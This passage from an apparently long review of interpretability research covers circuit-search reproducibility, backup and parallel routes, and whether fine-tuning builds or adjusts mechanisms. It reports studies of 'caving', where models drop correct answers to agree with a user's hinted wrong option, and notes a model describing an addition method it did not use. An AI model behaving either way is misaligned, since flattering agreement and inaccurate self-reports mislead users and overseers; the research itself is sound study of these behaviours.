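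This shows that the two kinds of network have the same representation at one stage of the computation. It is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary attention has already added the angles by the time the signal reaches the MLP. It doesn't show that the networks do the same thing afterwards, and the large differences in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured still need an explanation. The correction that Yip and colleagues found may be part of that explanation, since it shows how a network can start from the disc and finish with scores like a Clock's.

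### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Few tasks are understood as well as modular addition, so a practical test of whether two mechanisms are the same can't rely on knowing the candidate algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require this knowledge. They define sameness relative to a chosen level of detail because they found that a definition that doesn't specify the level has absurd consequences.

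Sun and Toneva's method makes variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, so each variant should use the same algorithm as the original. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants and 1 if it is closer to them only half the time. They measure closeness by how well a linear transformation turns one set of representations into the other, so a simple recoding, such as doubling one hidden unit, doesn't count as a difference.

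The similarity score was calibrated on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Two different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting algorithm paired with a duplicate-finding one scored 0.01. This suggests that sameness comes in degrees, and that labeling two sorting algorithms simply "same" or "different" would miss how similar they are.

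Sun and Toneva also compared OpenAI's GPT-2 models with the Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 for pairs of models from different families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and it is still unclear why.

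The method depends on an accurate starting circuit. If that circuit leaves out a component that matters, altering the supposedly irrelevant components can change the algorithm.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Automated searches for circuits don't always return the same one, which can make a single mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this by keeping the task the same and changing the words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the models' training text, or from a control sample that favoured common words as natural text does.

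The researchers searched for a circuit three times under each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, using new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. For one connection between components at a time, the search replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, and drops the connection if the model's output barely changes.

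Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, only slightly below the 0.39 for repeated searches within a single band. Two circuits of 100 connections would have an overlap of 0.37 if they shared 54. The circuits appeared to be specialised, but the differences between bands are weak evidence of this because repeated searches within a band differed almost as much. The circuits for rarer words were also larger in every model except the smallest.

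They next tried *transfer tests*, which run a circuit found under one condition on inputs from another. They started with the connections that the search had selected in all five conditions, then added those it had selected in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.76 in the condition they came from and by 0.73 in the others. The same number of random connections raised it by only 0.01. So the connections that looked specific to one condition helped almost as much in the others.

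The circuits also had a common core. In every model except the smallest, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy. In the largest model, the connections selected in all five conditions recovered only 14%, so requiring complete agreement between searches would have hidden the shared mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the one result that looked like specialisation to circuit size. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the smaller ones. A second task, choosing between "is" and "are" to match a subject, supports this explanation. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on that task, and the imbalance reversed in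 four of the five models. Connections from one frequency band still gave 94 to 99% of their benefit on the others.

They also tested the models without relying on the circuits, by replacing the residual stream at the last position of a copying prompt with the one from a prompt in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time. Using a prompt from the same band worked almost equally well, with a difference of at most 0.004.

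### Could the tests have found a real difference?

To test whether a method can detect more than one mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known routes. A cue at the start of each prompt determines which rule the model must use. Under one cue, it must find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token that followed. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and give the answer it memorised for that token during training.

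Of ten small transformers, seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that the routes were separate. Removing the attention heads in three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers had the opposite effect. The circuit search and the transfer tests then distinguished the two routes in all six models:

| | Words of different frequency, Pythia models | Copying and memorised answers, small transformers |
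| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap, repeated searches in one condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Share of the benefit that carries over to other conditions | 81–97% | −6% |

The two known routes overlapped much less than the results of comparable repeated searches did. The last row distinguishes the cases most clearly, because connections specific to one route gave no help on the other.

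The result also depended on how strictly the researchers tested a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the search selected at least one of them. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and the search selected two, all 50 stay intact. In the Pythia models, this looser test raised the strict core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest and by 0.85 in the largest. The looser test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete, and it can't distinguish two circuits that use the same components but connect them differently.

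The stricter test also has limits. The smallest advantage it could reliably detect for a circuit's own band was 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. All five models showed small advantages of 0.016 to 0.029. These disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues set the unused signals to zero instead of taking them from corrupted prompts, but zeroing them also left the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare. The search keeps or drops each connection for the whole prompt, so it would miss two routes that use the same connections at different positions. It would also miss different features inside one component. The two routes in the control task were far apart by design, and routes in an ordinary language model might differ more subtly.

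Word frequency did change the timing of the computation. When the researchers read the models' provisional predictions from the intermediate layers, those for rarer words settled 78 to 90% of the way through the model, compared with 61 to 72% for common words. The cause is unknown. Anyone who counts timing as part of a mechanism could say that rare and common words take different routes, but the evidence that they need different circuits is weak.

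### Several explanations of one network

One mechanism can appear as many circuits, and a single network can also fit several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of a certain kind. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

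One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and answer 1 if either holds. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the units, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found perfect matches for both algorithms in the same network, each in several places.

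They also worked in the other direction, first finding circuits that reproduced the network's answers and then interpreting them. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Some of this variety may not matter. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but someone interested only in the strategy could count them as one. The match with two different algorithms is harder to dismiss because it passed a causal test. These networks have only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits with equivalent performance in much larger models, which suggests the problem is not confined to toy networks.

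A researcher looking for a mechanism shift might explain a network by one algorithm at an early checkpoint and by another at a later one. If both explanations fit both checkpoints, the network may not have changed at all. The researcher can check for this by testing every candidate explanation at each checkpoint. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could also require several kinds of evidence for an explanation, or accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network's behaviour and give up the idea that only one is correct.

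### Tests of sameness, from weak to strong

Structural overlap is the easiest evidence to measure and the weakest for deciding whether two circuits are different mechanisms. A low overlap means little unless it is compared with the overlap between repeated searches in the same condition. A high overlap can also mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which an attention head kept the same role across differently worded prompts while the signals inside it changed.

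A transfer test is more informative because it measures whether a circuit found under one condition still works under the other. If it fails, the two conditions probably use different mechanisms, provided the circuits are similar in size and the test keeps only the selected connections. A pass is weaker evidence that the mechanism is the same, since a circuit large enough to contain two routes would pass under both conditions.

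Swapping internal states shows whether the rest of a model can use the activations from one condition in place of those from another. In the Pythia models, swaps worked best in the later layers. The model may already have found the answer by then, and two different routes could produce it in the same form, so a swap could succeed even if the routes differ. Conversely, swaps between two versions of a model can fail because of representational drift, even if the steps of the computation are unchanged.

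The most direct test uses inputs for which the candidate algorithms give different answers. The control task was designed to include such inputs, because the same words called for different answers under the two rules. For the Clock and the Pizza, the researcher first has to remove all but one frequency, since the complete networks answer everything correctly. On the 12-hour dial, a Clock would then give 10 for 8 + 2, while a Pizza would score every answer equally. The test can only choose between algorithms that somebody has thought of, but a result that fits none of them is also useful. Zhong and colleagues proposed the Pizza after finding a network whose scores did not behave as the Clock predicted.

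## Does one trained model hold several routes to the same answer?

A single trained model may contain two mechanisms for the same behaviour at once, in any of three arrangements. A *backup* contributes little until something damages the usual route. *Parallel routes* all run on every input, and the model combines their results. *Input-dependent routes* handle different inputs of the same task.

| Arrangement | Source of the answer on an ordinary input | Effect of removing one route |
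| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup | The main route | The backup takes over |
| Parallel routes | All the routes together | The answer weakens or changes, depending on what the others contribute |
| Input-dependent routes | Whichever route serves that input | The model fails on the inputs that route served |

A model that already holds two routes to the same answer can shift from one mechanism to the other without learning anything new.

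### Backups that act after damage

Researchers first found backups in *indirect object identification*, the name-completion task that He and colleagues later used to follow Pythia-160m through training. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to" with "Mary".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and the circuit they found has three main steps:

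1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Other heads steer later attention away from "John".
3. Three heads near the end of the model, the *name movers*, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They expected the model to fail, but the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name instead. Wang and colleagues called the eight heads with the largest effect "backup name movers". Four of them had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, so backups are not clearly distinct from weak parallel routes.

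They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training setting that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would reward a model for having backup parts. A year later, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout.

That model had seven billion weights and 32 layers, and the task was to complete 1,209 factual statements, such as one naming the sport Honus Wagner played. McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct and total effects. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

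This happened because later layers changed their outputs after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues named this the *hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The effect was largest in the middle layers, where it made up for about 70% of the loss. For example, ablating a layer that added 10 points to the answer's score would lower the final score by only about 3.

Only some of that 70% came from a second route to the answer. Several late MLPs normally lower the score of whichever answer is ahead, and they lowered it less when ablation weakened that answer. This restored part of the score without any other component retrieving the fact. By layer 23, almost all the compensation came from these MLPs.

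It is still unclear why training would protect a model against damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks a component, which would make backup components useful at that stage.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Wang and colleagues also described a case that is harder to detect, in which a model could run two identical circuits in parallel and answer correctly if either one produces the right answer. A researcher who finds only one of them can fully reproduce the model's performance without learning that the other exists.

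*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for such alternatives in GPT-2. It treats the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between components. The search keeps some connections, sets the signal on the rest to zero, and checks whether what remains still prefers the right name. This test is stricter than the one used in many studies, which fill the unused connections with signals from other prompts.

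The search gives each connection e an adjustable number σ(e) between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly it favours keeping that connection. It then tries to make the following sum small:

task error + λₛ × size + λ_c × success of the rest of the model + λₒ × overlap.

The λs set how much each term counts. Size is the average of σ(e) over all connections. The third term favours subgraphs that the rest of the model cannot do without. The last term is the *overlap penalty*:

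overlap = (1/N) × the sum of σ(e) over connections that earlier searches selected,

where N is the total number of connections. If λₛ and λₒ are equal, reusing an old connection costs twice as much as adding a new one. The search therefore moves to new connections wherever they work as well.

On indirect object identification, Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks they tried, such as grammatical agreement, pairs of successful subgraphs overlapped by 5% to 11%.

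They also ran the search 20 times on the same task. The subgraphs averaged 99.6% accuracy and together used 7,382 connections, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20 subgraphs. Without the overlap penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starting points, 20 connections appeared in every subgraph.

The runs had a common core of a kind, although it was tiny. The 11 shared connections reached more than 90% accuracy on their own, but did not match the full accuracy of the larger subgraphs. Chen and colleagues read the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core, but an intersection cannot grow as more runs are added, and 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly share no connections.

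### Does a circuit that works alone show what the whole model does?

Finding several subgraphs that each perform the task alone doesn't show that several mechanisms are active together whenever the model runs normally. Chen and colleagues conclude that they are, but some of their results count against this.

With the first subgraph removed, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing, even though it still had 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 missing connections were essential to the second subgraph, or signals from connections outside it overwhelmed it. In both cases, the second subgraph was not an independent route that could work without the first.

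A single computation can yield many sufficient circuits if it simply adds up contributions from its components. Suppose ten components each add one point to the right name's lead, and any positive lead gives the right answer. Any pair of components would then be enough to give the right answer, and a search could find five pairs that share no components. The intact model would still perform one computation, adding up all ten contributions.

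Chen and colleagues' theory is approximately that many different subsets of the contributions to a transformer's output must lead to the same answer. The output is roughly the sum of these contributions, there are enormously many subsets, and the right answer usually beats the alternatives by some margin. The researchers prove that such subsets exist under simplifying assumptions, including that the contributions add linearly. The proof explains why searches return so many circuits, but it doesn't require the circuits to use different procedures.

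The smallest subgraph that Chen and colleagues found has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, this subgraph chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues had already studied head 10.7 in the intact model, where it does the opposite. It attends to the right name and *lowers* that name's score, possibly to make the model less confident when it might be wrong. The difference probably arises because the three connections supply the head with words but no information about where to attend. The head would then give every word equal weight and lower a name's score once for each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher score. The isolated head would therefore reach the right answer by a method that the whole model does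 not use.

Chen and colleagues also removed these connections from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, as low as removing all three. Removing one connection already breaks the chain, so the model doesn't need the chain to answer. The drop after removing two must have another cause, such as other paths that use the same connections.

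The number of circuits a search can find also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. With another search method, the two least similar circuits for the name task overlapped by 6% when they only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Part of the apparent variety therefore comes from the weaker requirement.

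### Parallel routes in intact models

Better evidence for parallel routes comes from tracing how a model reaches an answer in an ordinary run, then intervening to check the trace. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute model built from *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. One feature might be active when a number ends in 6. They traced which features led to an answer, then suppressed or swapped those features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

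Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers and produces an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

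The "6 plus 9" feature in the last-digit path also helped the model predict the year of an academic citation from the journal's volume number. When researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Neither of these two paths can produce 95 by itself, so they are better described as two halves of one route than as two ways of adding. The model came closer to real duplication when it had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while a shortcut went straight from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step path was therefore strong enough to decide the answer, though the swap does not measure how much the shortcut normally contributes.

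Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Each account covers just one prompt, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise describes this kind of tracing as laborious and limited to individual examples. The results show that parallel paths exist in a working model, but not how common they are.

Parallel paths also appear in *chain-of-thought*, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures, so that it couldn't rely on stored facts. A typical puzzle states that tumpuses are bright, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright. At each step, the model has to produce the next word, such as "tumpus", which may already appear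 in the question, the steps written so far, or the worked examples at the start of the prompt.

Dutta and colleagues found that several attention heads, all in the second half of the model, wrote the answer in parallel. The researchers then traced the information back through the heads that supplied it. Some paths took the word from the question and others from the model's own written steps. A few took it from the worked examples, where the same word had a different role, so those paths reached the right word by the wrong reasoning.

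They conclude that the paths use different algorithms. The evidence for this is modest, since two heads can copy from different places by the same procedure. The model they traced was also not intact, because they first ablated the less important heads to make the tracing manageable, keeping a subset that retained about 90% of the model's accuracy. Some of the paths they saw could therefore have been backups that the ablation brought into use.

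*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey covering a wider set of studies, nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion. It describes chain-of-thought as a mixture of step-by-step computation, parallel shortcuts and occasional justification after the fact.

### Different routes for different inputs

Because most circuit searches average over many prompts, they can merge two routes into one circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and *entity binding*. In entity binding, a model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. They measured how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's preference for the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than the model with every component ablated.

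| Source of the circuit (Llama-3.1-8B) | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition prompts | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity-binding prompts | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit each failed on the other task's prompts, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. But the circuit from the mixture of both tasks did well on both, and you could not tell from its scores that it combined two mechanisms. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both.

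Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing inside single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter but not what the model had to do. For example, one variant of indirect object identification had two people and another had three. They found a circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests on 136 pairs, across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss was larger than random variation between prompt samples would explain.

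| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits worked on both variants in fewer than a third of the pairs. Some of the remaining pairs may still share a route, because when only one circuit transfers, the harder variant may use the easier variant's route with an extra step. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three.

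The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate routes, but even their circuits had a typical overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Other differences were gradual. In Qwen, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the eighth, and transfer weakened steadily as the positions grew further apart. That pattern looks more like one mechanism changing along the list than a switch between two mechanisms.

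To find such differences without knowing the variants in advance, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections mattered for each, then looked for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated the two variants well in all seven of the clearest pairs. The resulting circuits also split cleanly by variant in four of those pairs, and weakly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups split by variant in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, grouping did not consistently beat chance, so the method is more useful for suggesting that routes differ than for proving it.

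### How much does the unit of analysis matter?

Whether a task seems to have one route or many also depends on the size of the parts researchers examine. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks in five models. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

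They tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is *consistent* if the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, which they measured as the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It is *specific* if ablating it lowers accuracy on its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 20 on average, the specificity gap is 40 points.

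| Parts examined | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

At the level of attention heads and whole MLPs, each task seems to use one route on nearly every prompt. But ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own, so most of these components were general-purpose. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Two different routes could pass through the same MLPs, and an analysis at this level would count them as one.

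The neuron-level parts were much more specific to a task but hardly recurred between prompts. This may be because many neurons respond to the particular words or numbers in a prompt, which vary even when the procedure stays the same. Treating each set of neurons as a route would give almost every prompt its own route, so this level of detail is also wrong for counting routes.

The circuit that researchers find also depends on their search method. Li and Subramani used two standard ways of estimating which components are important. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less, on average, than the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks (0.23 versus 0.56). A researcher who changed methods between two checkpoints could easily mistake the resulting difference for a change in the model.

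### When a shift is only a change of balance

If a model already has two routes to an answer, its mechanism can change without a new route forming. Suppose that at one checkpoint route A adds 6 points to the right answer's lead and route B adds 2. At a later checkpoint, A adds 2 and B adds 6. The lead is 8 both times, so the model's answers and confidence are the same. A search for a small circuit would probably return A at the first checkpoint and B at the second, and the researcher might wrongly report that the model had learned a new mechanism.

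Whether this counts as a mechanism shift depends on how far A's contribution falls. If it falls to zero, the model reaches its answer by different steps, and the definition applies. If it falls from 6 points to 5, the model still uses the same steps, in slightly different proportions.

During grokking, training builds the rotation circuit and gradually shifts the model from relying on memorised answers to using that circuit. In Pythia-160m, the best single head came to carry the answer on fewer prompts. Other heads may have learned to carry it, or they may have been able to all along. The same uncertainty arises when a model answers from its prompt instead of from stored facts, since one set of weights can support both strategies.

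To separate the two possibilities, a researcher can take the components that carry the answer at the later checkpoint and measure their contribution at the earlier one. If they already contributed, at least part of the shift was a change in the balance between existing routes. If they contributed nothing, they may still have been backups, which don't show up in ordinary runs, so the researcher then has to ablate the old route at the earlier checkpoint and see whether these components take over. Only if they don't is there good reason to think that training built the new route between the two checkpoints.

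The prompts must also stay the same. If a researcher studies one checkpoint with mostly two-person sentences and another with mostly three-person sentences, the average circuit could differ even if no route in the model had changed or grown stronger.

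## Does fine-tuning build new mechanisms or adjust old ones?

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has working routes, and researchers disagree about what happens to them. Some think fine-tuning keeps the old components and changes only when and how strongly they act, which would make it a change of balance like the one described in the last section. Others think it connects the components in new ways, so that the fine-tuned model computes its answers differently.

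Fine-tuning is a less clean test case than grokking because developers fine-tune a model to change what it does, so in most experiments the behaviour changes along with the internals. The strict definition of a mechanism shift then applies only to inputs on which the model behaves the same way before and after fine-tuning.

### A wrapper around an old ability

The idea that fine-tuning makes only a small addition to what a model can already do comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained a small transformer to count letters in strings. Almost all of the counting examples were for the letter a, and only one in a thousand was for b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a. The model could therefore take a shortcut by counting the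 a's as before and adding one.

The fine-tuned model used the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one, so it counted b's well on strings with one more b than a and badly on others. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. If f is the old ability (counting a's) and g is the wrapper (adding one), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). A string with four a's therefore gets the answer 5, however many b's it contains.

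If this account is right, removing the wrapper should restore the old ability. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made them count a's again and lowered their accuracy on the new task. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations.

Jain and colleagues then tried *reverse fine-tuning*, retraining the model on its original task. The model could count a's perfectly again after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count b's from the start needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When the original model had been trained more on b's before fine-tuning, it recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

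The same test was repeated with models that write simple children's stories and had been fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a comparison model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the comparison model. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each is probably based on only 16 stories. However, all six fine-tuned models produced more twists than the comparison model at that point, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

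A wrapper is almost the reverse of a mechanism shift, since the behaviour changes while most of the computation stays the same. Getting a wrapper also seems to depend on a low learning rate. When the rate was ten times higher, the probe for the number of a's became less accurate in the model that had rarely been trained on b's. Jain and colleagues had also built a shortcut into the data, which made a wrapper an easy solution.

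Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about larger models in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They studied entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds the key. Fine-tuning strengthened the circuit that the original model already used and added a few components to it.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise an objection to this evidence in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. Such studies tend to use tasks the model already does well, or to fine-tune it on general data that doesn't target the task, so training is unlikely to build new mechanisms.

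### Following a circuit through post-training

A more recent study of a behaviour that matters in practice supports the adjustment view. Developers turn a pretrained *base model* into an assistant in several stages, together called *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it learns to favour the better answer in each pair. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it produces its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

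Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied what they call *caving*, in which a model gives up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. For example, a model might answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but switch to B once the user adds "I think the answer is B." They also tested three other cues: a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example that gives the same question a wrong label. A common explanation for caving is that post-training teaches models to agree with people. If so, the mechanism that causes it should be missing or much weaker in the base model.

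The researchers first located the mechanism with activation patching. For each attention head, they replaced its output at the end of the prompt with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how often this restored the correct answer. They then patched the eight most effective heads together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. Most of the test cases were new, but in Llama about a fifth had also been used to select the heads.

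The four cues share most of this circuit. When Gupta and colleagues chose the heads using three kinds of cue, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by the fourth. However, the top eight heads in Qwen-2.5-14B reversed only 44% of switches. On questions with free-form answers, patching the circuit reversed 16% of switches in a small Gemma model and 7% in Llama, where random heads did nearly as well.

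### Are the heads older than the assistant?

Gupta and colleagues copied weights from the base model into the assistant to test whether post-training had rewritten these heads. They chose three *readers*, which attend mainly to the letter of the hinted option, and three *writers*, which strongly affect the answer but usually attend elsewhere. The copied weights determine what a head looks for and what it writes to the residual stream.

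If post-training had built caving into those weights, the copy should have reduced it, but it did not do so in Tulu-3-8B, an assistant built on Llama's base model. The SFT checkpoint chose the hinted option on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and on 81% to 82% afterwards. Copying weights can change this behaviour, since copying the first twelve layers of the SFT model into the base model raised the base model's rate of choosing the hinted option from 21% to 90%.

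This is good evidence that the difference between the two models is not in the copied weights. It doesn't show that the heads do the same thing in both models, since a copied head still gets its input from the surrounding layers. Copying in the other direction, from assistant to base, provides little evidence because the base model answers few questions correctly in the assistant's chat format.

The chat format also explains why post-training appears to create caving. It marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's, and most base models can't use it well. On questions that both Llama models answered correctly without a cue, the base model never caved in chat format, while the post-trained model caved on 48%. When both read the questions as plain text, the base model caved on 75% and the post-trained model on 58%. Across six pairs of models tested in plain text, post-training clearly reduced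 caving in four and may have raised it in one.

Very little training makes the base model switch to a hinted option in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, using *LoRA*, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The resulting models chose the hinted option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the full SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Even training on 200 examples of code produced rates of 81% to 91%. Patching the eight heads already found in Llama's official assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on ordinary examples. The short training had therefore connected the chat format to an existing circuit.

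Without a cue, these models answered 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the SFT model, so they were not simply small copies of the full assistant.

A test without any training supports the same conclusion. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of choosing the hinted option from 22% to 69%. Since the weights didn't change, the base model must already have had what it needed to follow the hint. On 41 questions that it answered correctly either way, the hint changed 46% of its answers after the dialogue and none after the same text without the chat roles. Gupta and colleagues also tried dialogues in which the user states a false fact, to see whether the role markers alone were enough. That control failed because the model almost never gave either the correct or the hinted answer.

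### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, strengthens the cues' effect. Gupta and colleagues measured *susceptibility*, which is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option. They compared the DPO checkpoint with the final one in the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model families, using only questions that both checkpoints answered correctly without a cue. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points. The exception was the 70-billion-weight Tulu model, where reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-weight version.

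To find where this increase comes from, they exchanged attention patterns between the checkpoints. They ran both on the same prompt and recorded how much weight each head gave to each token. They then ran one checkpoint again with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the readers, and left everything else as it was. The measure of success is

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own),

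where S is susceptibility. If a cue adds 0.30 to the wrong option's probability in the DPO checkpoint and 0.36 in the final one, an M of 0.7 means that the swap moves the DPO checkpoint from 0.30 to about 0.34.

For suggested answers, M was at least 0.72 in Tulu and at least 0.61 in OLMo, whichever checkpoint received the other's patterns. The swap didn't damage answers to questions without a cue. A change in where the model attends can therefore produce most of the effect of reinforcement learning on this behaviour. Swapping only the heads' *queries*, the signals that determine what a position attends to, gave an M of 0.46 to 0.57, so a large part of the effect lies in the queries.

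Gupta and colleagues set pass marks for their experiments in advance and list thirteen that they missed. Several concern the effect of reinforcement learning, including these six:

| Test | Requirement set in advance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention swap in six layers | More than twice the effect of the strongest control | Missed in Tulu, where two controls reached 0.63 to 0.74 |
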